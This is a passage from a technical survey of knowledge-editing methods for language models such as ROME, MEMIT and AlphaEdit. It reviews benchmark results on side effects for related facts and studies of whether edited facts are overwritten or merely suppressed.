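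| IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 |
| Indirect prompt, but only shallow layers edited | 15.1 | 99.6 |
| Deeper layers edited, but with the direct prompt | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Second edit only | 23.1 | 66.6 |

Using the indirect prompt or editing deeper layers helped little alone, but doing both nearly doubled PMET's accuracy. This is better evidence for a particular site than a successful edit alone, because the same indirect prompt failed at the shallow layers. The edited model still answered most of the combined questions incorrectly.

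*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also splits an edit across layers, but for general rules instead of chains of facts. In GPT-J, tracing effects peaked at layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula and verbal description, and at layers 13 to 15 for specific instances of the rule. The method therefore edits a separate group of layers for each kind of content. All these effects were strongest at the last subject token, so the method changes the depth of the edit but keeps the usual token.

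### The last relation token

Editing at the usual token has a different weakness, because all facts about a subject share one key there. An edit to Lionel Messi's native language can therefore also change the model's answer about his club.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) moved the edit to the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of". The hidden state there can depend on both the subject and the relation. To support this choice, they repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last relation token had an average effect of 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 at other positions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the last relation token is also the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

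They also found that words associated with the relation became more prominent in that token's hidden state up to about layer 36 of 48. Their method, RETS (Relation-focused Editing for auto-regressive Transformer LMs with Subject constraints), edits one MLP at about that depth: layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, layer 18 in GPT-J and layer 23 in Llama-2-7B.

At this position, prompts about different subjects can produce similar keys if they ask about the same relation. RETS therefore collects keys from prompts about other subjects in a matrix Kᵣ and adds them to the key covariance in ROME's formula:

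Δ = L((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k)ᵀ

The extra term penalizes changes to the outputs for those subjects. L is scaled so that the edited key still receives its full change.

To measure spillover between relations, Liu and colleagues extended CounterFact with prompts for other facts about the edited subject. An answer counts as preserved if the original object remains more probable than the inserted one, so the unedited model scores 100% by construction. Efficacy was at least 99.9% in every row below.

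| Model and editor | Generalisation | Neighbouring subjects preserved | Other relations preserved | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 622.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 577.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without Kᵣ | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 | 626.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 620.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 542.4 |
| GPT-J, RETS without Kᵣ | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 | 618.1 |

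After ROME changed Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL's output for his club was Shanghai Shenhua. After the same edit with RETS, the output was still FC Barcelona.

RETS preserves far more of the subject's other facts, but it loses about 25 points of generalisation and some protection for neighbouring subjects. This agrees with the ROME sweep, where editing tokens after the subject also gave worse results on the standard tests. Protecting other subjects through Kᵣ also seems to damage the text, since adding it made fluency fall sharply from a near-normal level.

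Liu and colleagues describe RETS as the most balanced method, but its average over the four accuracy measures was only slightly above ROME's on GPT-2 XL (79.7 against 78.4) and slightly below it on GPT-J (80.7 against 81.7). On Llama-2-7B, RETS preserved more of the subject's other facts than ROME (83.1% against 53.6%) but scored lower on generalisation (74.6% against 93.4%).

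## Benchmark tests of side effects on related facts

RETS protects a subject's other facts at the expense of its neighbours, and CounterFact's standard specificity score would register only the loss. Related facts can go wrong in several ways, and each has its own cause. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

| Side effect | Prompt | Wanted answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar subject changes too | "The Louvre is in" | Paris | Rome |
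| Another relation of the same subject changes | "The Eiffel Tower is named after" | Gustave Eiffel | Rome |
| A fact that should follow does not change | "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | Italy | France |
| The reversed statement does not change | "The famous iron tower in Rome is the" | Eiffel Tower | Anything else |

A single edit can cause all four. The new vector may make the model answer "Rome" when asked about the tower, but not "Italy" when asked which country the tower is in.

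### Similar subjects

The edit to the Eiffel Tower also changes what the model recalls about the Louvre because the two subjects' keys overlap. In ROME, any other key receives a fraction α of the intended change, and α grows with that key's overlap with the edited one. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted changes mainly to correlations in the model's latent space, which may not match the connections people see between facts.

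CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test directly for side effects on related facts. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that unedited LLaMA3-8B scored 90.0% on these prompts under the pairwise rule. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, the score was 77.2% with AlphaEdit and 70.1% with MEMIT.

One remedy is to reduce the overlap, as SUIT does by removing the part of the key that many subjects share. Another is to include a neighbour in the search for the new vector. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, add one term to the usual loss:

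−log P[o | neighbour's prompt, with δ added]

Here δ is the change to the hidden state and o is the original object. If an edit makes Honda the producer of the iPad, the model must still name Apple as the producer of the iPhone 11 when the same δ is applied. The extra term does not change the keys, so a neighbour such as the iPhone 11 may receive as much of the change as before, but the term favours a δ that does less harm there.

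The table compares ordinary and neighbour-assisted editing on CounterFact. An answer counts only if it is the model's top choice.

| Model and editor | Generalisation, ordinary | Generalisation, with neighbour | Specificity, ordinary | Specificity, with neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 38 | 36 | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 31 | 29 | 67 | 85 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 79 | 75 | 63 | 81 |
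| GPT-J, PMET | 72 | 69 | 65 | 80 |
| Llama-2-7B, PMET | 72 | 47 | 70 | 26 |

In the two GPT models, specificity rose by 15 to 34 points and generalisation fell by 2 to 4. The method damaged Llama-2-7B, and efficacy also dropped, from 96% to 62%. The neighbour used in the search has the same relation and original object as the test neighbours, so the gains in specificity may be smaller for subjects that resemble the edited one in some other way.

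Baghel and colleagues combined this remedy with iterative editing, which addresses edits that fail. MEMIT usually makes only part of the change it computes, so iterative editing repeats the whole procedure on the edited model, searching for new hidden states and updating the weights again. It stops when the edited model predicts the new objects about as well as it would if the computed hidden states were inserted directly.

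| Model and editor | Rounds | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 1 | 96.3 | 52.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 3 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 1 | 94.7 | 50.3 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 3 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 1 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 2 | 14.3 | 9.7 | 6.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, repetition helped the edits carry over to paraphrases but lowered specificity by 6 to 9 points. The algebra predicts this trade-off, because a neighbour receives a fixed fraction of whatever change reaches the edited subject. AlphaEdit's projection did not prevent the loss. Repetition also ruined the model in 5 of the 15 settings Baghel and colleagues tried. They suggest using it only where sequential editing already works with the model and editor.

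### Neighbourhood tests that mention the edited fact

The standard neighbourhood prompt for the Louvre never mentions the Eiffel Tower, but related subjects often appear together in real text. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces CounterFact+, a stricter test that puts the edited fact in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The original test asks only for Montesquieu's native language, while CounterFact+ states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English before asking the same question.

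The 2023 scores below show how often the model still preferred the neighbour's true answer to the inserted one after a single edit.

| Model and editor | Original prompts | With the edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
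| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also did worse on the stricter prompts, perhaps because models tend to repeat words from the prompt, so the fair comparison is with the unedited model on the same prompts. On GPT-J, ROME's deficit grew from 4 points to 30, and MEMIT's from 1 point to 23. Constrained fine-tuning did better on these prompts, but it fails on many paraphrases.

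The added sentence names the edited subject before the neighbour's name appears, so overlap between keys does not explain the extra damage. W produces the new vector at "Darrieux", and later tokens can attend to it whatever the next sentence is about. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". In one of their examples, GPT-2 Medium was edited with ROME to place the Louvre in Rome. Mentioning the Louvre then made the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

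The Louvre edit also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison between "Paris" and "Rome" cannot detect. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' next-token predictions. On GPT-J, putting the edited fact before the prompt raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. Both models received the same prompt, so the tendency to repeat words explains less of the difference.

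In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on new data and got almost the same results for GPT-J: 64.8% before editing, 32.6% after ROME and 39.3% after MEMIT.

### Other facts about the same subject

The new vector is present at "Tower" regardless of what follows in the prompt, so one that is too strong can make "Rome" appear in answers to unrelated questions about the tower.

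Zhang and colleagues use "editing overfit" to mean that an edited model gives the new object an unusually high probability in response to questions that involve the edited subject or relation, even when the object could not be the answer. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, their benchmark, EVOKE, tests the model on when Microsoft was founded (same subject, different relation), who founded Amazon (same relation, different subject) and which university Microsoft's founder attended (two facts combined).

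The table gives the average probability that GPT-J assigns to the new object on each kind of question. The new object is always a wrong answer to these questions. The last column covers paraphrases, where the new object is the right answer, and gives the share on which it is more probable than the old object. LTI is a remedy described below.

| Editor | Same subject, other relation | Same relation, other subject | Two facts combined | Paraphrases |
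|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.5% | 56.5% | 42.5% | 97.7% |
| ROME | 54.2% | 2.5% | 41.0% | 99.3% |
| ROME with LTI | 10.2% | 0.7% | 11.1% | 96.3% |
| MEMIT | 33.5% | 1.0% | 25.8% | 95.2% |
| MEMIT with LTI | 20.0% | 0.6% | 16.4% | 91.0% |

After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new object more than half of the total probability on questions about the subject's other properties. The right answer was more likely than the new object on only 6.8% of these questions, down from 80.4% before editing. Results on questions about other subjects barely changed, whereas fine-tuning disturbed results on both groups. The locate-then-edit methods therefore protect most other subjects, as their equations are designed to do, but not the model's other knowledge about the edited subject. CounterFact's specificity score measures only the effects on other subjects.

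Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, measured the same problem in models' answers. They defined the over-editing rate as the share of questions about other relations that the edited model answers with the new object, and the unchanging rate as the share it answers as it did before the edit. They plotted the results without listing the values. ROME and MEMIT both had high over-editing rates and low unchanging rates.

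The two rates can differ. Pan and colleagues changed the American actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2. The model then gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and as Hungary after the MEMIT edit. The over-editing rate counts neither error because neither answer contains the new object. One possible reason for these answers is that the search found a vector associated with central European musicians.

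Their main results do give figures for a related measure, relation specificity, the share of other answers about the subject that stay the same. For LLaMA-3-8B they were:

| Editor | Other relations unchanged | Other objects of the edited relation kept | Implied facts correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.7% | 607.1 |
| ROME | 41.9% | 31.5% | 21.2% | 591.4 |
| MEMIT | 39.5% | 32.4% | 20.7% | 570.1 |
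| PMET | 60.6% | 41.6% | 21.3% | 596.2 |
| FiNE | 90.5% | 63.0% | 22.4% | 567.1 |

A single ROME or MEMIT edit changed about 60% of the model's other answers about the subject. Pan and colleagues' method, FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), changed fewer than 10%. FiNE scores each MLP neuron by how much it contributes to the old answer at the last token of the prompt, then changes the output vectors of the top five neurons for each token of that answer. Activity at the last token depends on the relation as well as the subject, which would explain why FiNE has fewer side effects, as it does for RETS.

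Models edited with FiNE produced the least fluent text in the table. On GPT-J, FiNE still worked with 100 to 800 edits, but less well than with single edits. The comparison barely tests whether edits affect similar subjects, because fewer than 1% of the dataset's locality prompts change the subject.

#### Attempts to reduce overfit

Zhang and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfit before proposing their own. Limiting the weight change more tightly in fine-tuning reduced overfit but also weakened the edits. Using MEMIT to insert up to 1,000 facts at once made little difference, because each fact still had only a few examples. Adding paraphrases of the edited fact made overfit worse, probably because it taught the model to produce the new object after more wordings. Adding true facts about the same subject helped on all four overfit tests.

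Their remedy, LTI (Learn the Inference), uses the unedited model as a guide, because a model given "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" in its prompt can usually apply the statement without repeating "Steve Jobs" everywhere. LTI keeps the ordinary loss for the new object and adds two penalties. The first penalizes differences between the subject's state in a later layer and its state in the unedited model when the new fact is in the prompt. The second penalizes differences between the two models' output distributions. Without the second penalty, ROME's results were about the same as without LTI.

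With LTI, the probability that the ROME-edited model gave the new object on other questions about the subject fell from 54.2% to 10.2%, which is still 16 times the unedited level. The average probability of the right answer rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%, and 3.5% is about half the level before editing. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of 3 to 4 points on paraphrases a reasonable trade-off.

### Facts that should follow from the edit

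An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change its country to Italy. A model that worked out the country from the city would need no further edit, but a model can also associate the tower directly with France, and the new vector is optimized only to produce "Rome". If a question refers to the tower without naming it, the edited key may also never occur at the edited layer.

RippleEdits was the first broad test of such consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built it from about 5,000 edits, using recently added Wikidata facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects. It tests facts up to two steps away from the edit, under six criteria. Their example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

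| Criterion | Question after the edit | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Carminowe |
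| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still a sibling of Prince? | Yes |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test whether the edit spreads too far, and the other four criteria test whether it spreads far enough. None of the six tests whether the edit changes facts about similar subjects, so RippleEdits complements CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts.

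In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found that the methods did poorly on most criteria. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, and edits to popular subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best but still left many errors.

Later results are no better for facts that follow logically from an edit. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT inserted 99.8% of RippleEdits' popular-subject edits into Llama-3-8B-Instruct but got only 18.6% of the logical consequences right. Such scores need a baseline, because an unedited model can already give the expected answer to some questions. In Pan and colleagues' test, editing LLaMA-3-8B with ROME, MEMIT, PMET or FiNE had essentially no effect on its score for implied facts, which was 21.7% before editing and 20.7% to 22.4% after.

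The failure lies at least partly in the edit, because GPT-J can draw many of the conclusions from a prompt. When Pan and colleagues put the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 59.0% of the implied questions correctly, compared with 16.1% after a ROME edit.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether the similarity between the gradients for an edited fact and a related fact predicts how well the related fact changes after ROME and MEMIT edits.

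#### Questions that combine facts

MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) tests whether a model can combine an edited fact with other facts to answer a question. Ordinary ROME and MEMIT edits do poorly on it, apparently in part because they leave deeper layers unchanged, as described earlier.

Another reason for the low scores is editing overfit, in which the edited model favors the new object even when it is the wrong answer. For example, after an edit that names Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder, the model might answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which university Microsoft's founder attended. In the EVOKE test, ROME raised GPT-J's average probability for the right answer to combined questions from 5.2% to 18.0%, but it raised the new object's probability from 0.3% to 41.0%. LTI cut the new object's probability to 11.1%. This did not make the model more likely to reach the right answer, whose probability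 was slightly lower than with ROME, at 17.2%.

#### Inserting the consequences as well

ChainEdit inserts some consequences of an edit along with the edit itself. It searches Wikidata for relations that tend to occur together, such as a person's mother and their father's spouse, and uses a language model to identify which of these patterns generally hold. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a rule might be that a landmark is in the same country as its city. The editor would query the model for Rome's country, then insert both "Rome" and "Italy" as facts about the tower.

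With this addition, MEMIT's score for logical consequences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, and the success rate when the subject was referred to by another name fell from 75.7% to 65.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower edit success to the problem described earlier, in which two facts about one subject share a key but need different values. A version of MEMIT designed for edits with the same subject brought edit success back to 98.2% and scored 61.5% on logical consequences.

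The gain was limited, with accuracy on questions that combine facts rising only from 34.3% to 37.4%. Dong and colleagues also looked for rules about the relations that RippleEdits uses, which gave the method an advantage on this benchmark. Some rules allow more than one update. For example, if an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either one could take on the other's father.

#### Problems with scoring implied facts

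A benchmark can also count an error against an edit that did not cause it. Suppose an edit changes where someone studied, and a question then asks for the city of that university. The expected answer comes from Wikidata. If the model already placed the university in a different city, it may apply the edit correctly and still fail the question. Dong and colleagues propose dropping questions that depend on facts the model does not recall, rewriting the expected answers to match what the model does recall, or stating the missing fact in the prompt.

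RippleEdits also scores an edit's consequences only if the edit passes a check that the model now gives the new fact. Park and Jo made 100 edits under each of several conditions, and between 18 and 99 passed in each. Averages over such different groups are hard to compare, because an editor that succeeds only on easy facts is scored only on the consequences of those facts.

### Reversed statements

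After the edit, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and "The famous iron tower in Rome is the" with "Eiffel Tower". The second prompt does not contain the tower's name, so W does not receive the tower's key before the model has to answer, and the edit was not designed for the key W receives at "Rome". The edit therefore stores the fact in only one direction, even if it works well on paraphrases.

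Meng and colleagues acknowledge that MEMIT handles directional relations and does not cover even symmetric ones. Being someone's sibling is symmetric, so the Carminowe question in RippleEdits tests reversal. The benchmark groups such questions with other logical consequences, so its scores do not show how often reversal alone fails. ChainEdit's rules include inverse relations, which lets an editor insert the reversed statement as a second fact.

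Rome has many landmarks, so a second edit that makes "Eiffel Tower" the answer for Rome could displace the Colosseum. When Pan and colleagues edited relations that can have several objects, LLaMA-3-8B kept only 31.5% of the other objects after ROME and 63.0% after FiNE. Stopping the model from naming the Eiffel Tower as the famous iron tower in Paris would require a third edit.

### Changes outside the listed relations

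These benchmarks test only relations that someone thought to list. RippleEdits uses a fixed set of relations, each with hand-written templates and rules. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects because these subjects share the edited relation and its original object. If an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also changed what a model writes about French engineering or the height of radio masts, neither benchmark would be likely to detect it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that their test came from inspecting failures by hand and does not cover conversations.

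Liu and colleagues try to measure side effects without relying on a list of related facts. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench, adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, the relation or the whole prompt in a CounterFact prompt. It passes the same noisy input through the model before and after editing and compares the final token's hidden states by cosine similarity. A score of 100 means the two states point in the same direction. A second score makes the same comparison on ordinary text prompts related to the original fact. The results below are for 1,000 edits.

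| Model and editor | Efficacy | CounterFact specificity | Stability on noisy inputs | Stability on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.6 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 83.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 94.3 | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 98.6 | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |

On LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 7 points higher than MEMIT on CounterFact specificity but was no more stable on noisy inputs. Protecting the neighbouring facts that CounterFact tests therefore did not bring a matching reduction in broader drift.

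It is less clear how much of that drift is harmful. If the noise is mild, the input still refers to the edited subject, so the model's state should change, and a perfectly stable score would mean that the edit had failed to carry over. Strong noise may produce an input unlike anything the model would ever receive in practice. The same noise level can be mild for one model and strong for another, depending on the size of their embeddings, so scores are hard to compare between models. A change in direction may also leave the model's answer unchanged. The text score avoids artificial inputs, but it again depends on a list of prompts.

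Liu and colleagues also use the noisy prompts during editing. EVK-Align, their addition to AlphaEdit, penalises any δ that changes the model's predictions on these prompts. On LLaMA3-8B it raised CounterFact specificity from 77.2% to 80.0% and stability on noisy inputs from 83.3 to 84.4, but lowered generalisation from 91.8% to 90.4%. In a separate comparison, a tenfold stronger penalty raised specificity by 2.1 points and lowered efficacy by 1.2 points and generalisation by 1.1.

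## Inspecting edited models: is the old fact overwritten?

Two changes inside a model could produce the same answers on a benchmark. The new value may replace the information that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or it may outweigh that information while leaving it in the model, which researchers call suppression. The difference matters most when an edit is meant to remove something, such as personal information, because suppressed information could come back.

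The algebra allows for both. ROME makes W return v for the key k, so at that key the matrix's old output is gone. But the rest of the model is unchanged, and for another key k₂ the edited matrix returns

Wk₂ + α(v − Wk)

where α is the fraction of the change that reaches k₂. Suppose some added context alters the subject's key so that α falls to 0.2, while Wk₂ stays close to Wk. The output is then about 0.8Wk + 0.2v, which is mostly the old one. An edit can therefore be exact for one prompt and nearly absent for another.

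### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that all edits depend on. They trained a binary mask, a matrix of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps some of the edited weights and sets the others to zero.

For ROME, they made 3,000 separate CounterFact edits covering ten relations and saved the edited matrix from each. They trained a single mask for all of these matrices, swapping them in and out during training. The training loss favoured masks that made the old object more probable than the new one, removed at most about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits to other facts. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer only, and tested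 it on 1,000 different edits.

The mask contains no information about the test facts, so if it restores their old answers, those answers must come from the weights that remain. If each edit depended on weights specific to its own fact, a mask fitted to one set of edits should fail on another.

In the table, an edit counts as reversed if the old object becomes more probable than the new one. The last column gives a stricter measure, the share of test prompts on which the masked model's top prediction matches the unedited model's.

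| Editor and model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed | Same top prediction (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

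In summary, Holmov and colleagues report that the masks reversed 80% of training edits and over 70% of test edits, though the results for ROME on Qwen2.5 fall slightly short. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten relations absent from training.

Edits could also be reversed more crudely, by setting to zero the 30% of weights that each edit had changed most. This reversed more than 90% of edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. The trained mask needed to remove fewer weights, and only 18% of those it removed were among the weights ROME had changed most.

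Holmov and colleagues also made new ROME edits with the mask active, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. The result shows that ROME's ordinary update depends on those weights, but ROME computes that update as if it could change every entry of W. An update designed to change only the unmasked entries, which are the large majority, could in principle still make W return v for k.

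### Excess attention in later layers

To see how edits change the model's answer, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer's MLP and attention outputs added to the answer's raw score. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited MLP's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention's contribution then jumped in the layers above, while the later MLPs behaved much as they did for unedited facts. In LLaMA-3.2, the jump came later, at layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these jumps in both models.

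They argue that the edit writes an unusually strong signal at the subject and that later attention layers pick up too much of it, so the original fact never appears in the output. In their view, this also explains why facts implied by an edit often fail to change.

The measurements fit this account but do not rule out that the edit replaced the old fact. Attention has to carry the answer from the subject to the last token whether or not the old fact survives. Its contribution can also grow because the vector it copies is stronger, even if the attention weights stay the same. The LLaMA-3.2 figures are also doubtful because the average probability of the new object after a ROME edit was only 0.02%. This is hard to reconcile with successful edits and may mean that the test scored the wrong token.

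The return of the old answers is better evidence than the attention pattern that the old fact was suppressed rather than overwritten. But it does not show that the edited matrix still supplies those answers, because they may come from other layers.

### Removing the edit's strongest components

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed edits without training. They used singular value decomposition to write the edited matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by strength, then removed the strongest few. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

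One study tested 310 ROME edits, checking whether the edited model's next token matched the unedited model's after some components were dropped. The best match rates were 94.5% for GPT-2 XL, 80.0% for both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.9% for Qwen2.5. The method removed the new answer more reliably than it recovered the old one. With 14 components dropped, GPT-J gave the inserted object in only 2.3% of cases, so it gave neither answer in nearly a fifth of cases.

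This is weaker evidence about the edited model than it may seem. The edited matrix is the old matrix plus a rank-one update, so subtracting that update exactly would restore every old answer, however the edit had changed the model's behaviour. The result shows that an outsider can approximate the subtraction without knowing which fact changed.

### Edits that revert in context

The old answer can also return without any change to the edited weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new object in response to ordinary prompts but returns to the original when certain text precedes the prompt. They used three kinds of such text, all related to the original answer.

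With one kind, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverted in 70.3% of cases after PMET edits and 72.5% after AlphaEdit edits, compared with 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. With another, the rates for all four editors were between 34% and 41%. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so these rates don't estimate how often edits fail in general.

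To trace the cause, they ran the edited model on the plain prompt and again with the added text, then copied one hidden state at a time from the second run into the first.

- At the last subject token, the copied state lowered the probability of the new answer, mainly in early layers. The old answer still ranked below the new one there, so the added text seemed to weaken the edit without restoring the old fact at that position.
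- At the last prompt token, copying states in later layers made the old answer more probable than the new one.

Certain attention heads in later layers seemed to bring the old answer to the last prompt token. When Xie and colleagues set the outputs of these heads to zero, the old answer's average probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points across three models, and the new answer's rose by 3 to 14. In Llama 3 after ROME edits, the old answer was still more likely than the new one (35.6% versus 20.7%), so these heads were only part of the cause.

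These heads may be retrieving a stored fact, which would agree with the earlier evidence that attention weights hold some factual associations. But the added text can contain the original answer, and the heads may be copying it, so even a model that had lost the fact could fail this test in the same way.

### Recovery with a shared prefix

Baser, Yeo and colleagues largely avoid this problem in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026). They trained a single prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the prompt, on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. The prefix cannot contain the answers to facts it was not trained on.

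The tests covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with five editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80% of the test facts. With AlphaEdit, it restored 80%, 82% and 85% in the three models, so AlphaEdit's projection did not make the old answers harder to recover. Masks trained in the same comparison restored 73% on average. An ordinary-text version of the prefix restored 49%.

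The prefix seems to work largely by changing the subject's key, so that the key receives only a fraction of the edit, as described at the start of this section. In MEMIT-edited models, the prefix reduced the size of the update's output, ‖Δk‖, by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. This cannot fully explain why the prefix recovers some facts, because the reduction was about as large for facts it failed to recover.

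The same prefixes also helped unedited models, raising the share of facts they recalled correctly from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. The prefixes therefore do more than cancel an edit, and they may elicit facts through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The masks lowered recall in unedited models in 14 of 15 settings. In GPT-2 XL, one mask cut it from 21.7% to 4.4%, so the masks also remove weights that the unedited model needs to recall facts.

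As the 21.7% figure shows, unedited GPT-2 XL got most of these facts wrong. "Recovery" here means restoring the model's earlier prediction, so it often restores a wrong answer. Baser and colleagues also caution that recovering an answer does not show that the fact is intact in any particular internal representation.

### Damage to entities that were not edited

An edit may distort the structure that the model uses to represent many facts at once, rather than replace or suppress a single fact. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a model small enough for them to know the structure in advance.

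They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three unrelated circular orders. In each order, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random paths through these facts. Before editing, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts in each order, and its hidden states for the entities formed a ring that matched that order.

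An edit then gave an entity a new neighbour, between one and four places from the correct one. To measure the distortion, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between the hidden states of every pair of entities before the edit (D₀) and after it (D₁):

R = ‖D₁ − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

R is zero if every distance stays the same. When the new neighbour was one place away from the correct one, edits lowered recall by less than 2 percentage points. The table shows how larger moves affected an order that the edit did not involve.

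| Editor | R, two places | R, four places | Fall in recall, two places | Fall in recall, four places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.9 | 28.7 | 67.0 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 7.5 | 7.7 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.9 | 7.0 | 47.5 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 6.1 | 6.3 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

Edits that corrected the model's own mistakes also reduced recall on the uninvolved order, by 22 points with ROME, 7 with MEMIT, 4 with AlphaEdit and 2 with PMET. Across ROME's corrective edits, distortion explained 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy.

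However, distortion does not fully explain the fall in recall. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, R barely rose between two places and four, yet recall fell by another 18 or 19 points. The toy model also exaggerates the danger because its hidden states have only 24 entries for 2,048 entities, so the entities' representations must overlap heavily. LLaMA3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries.

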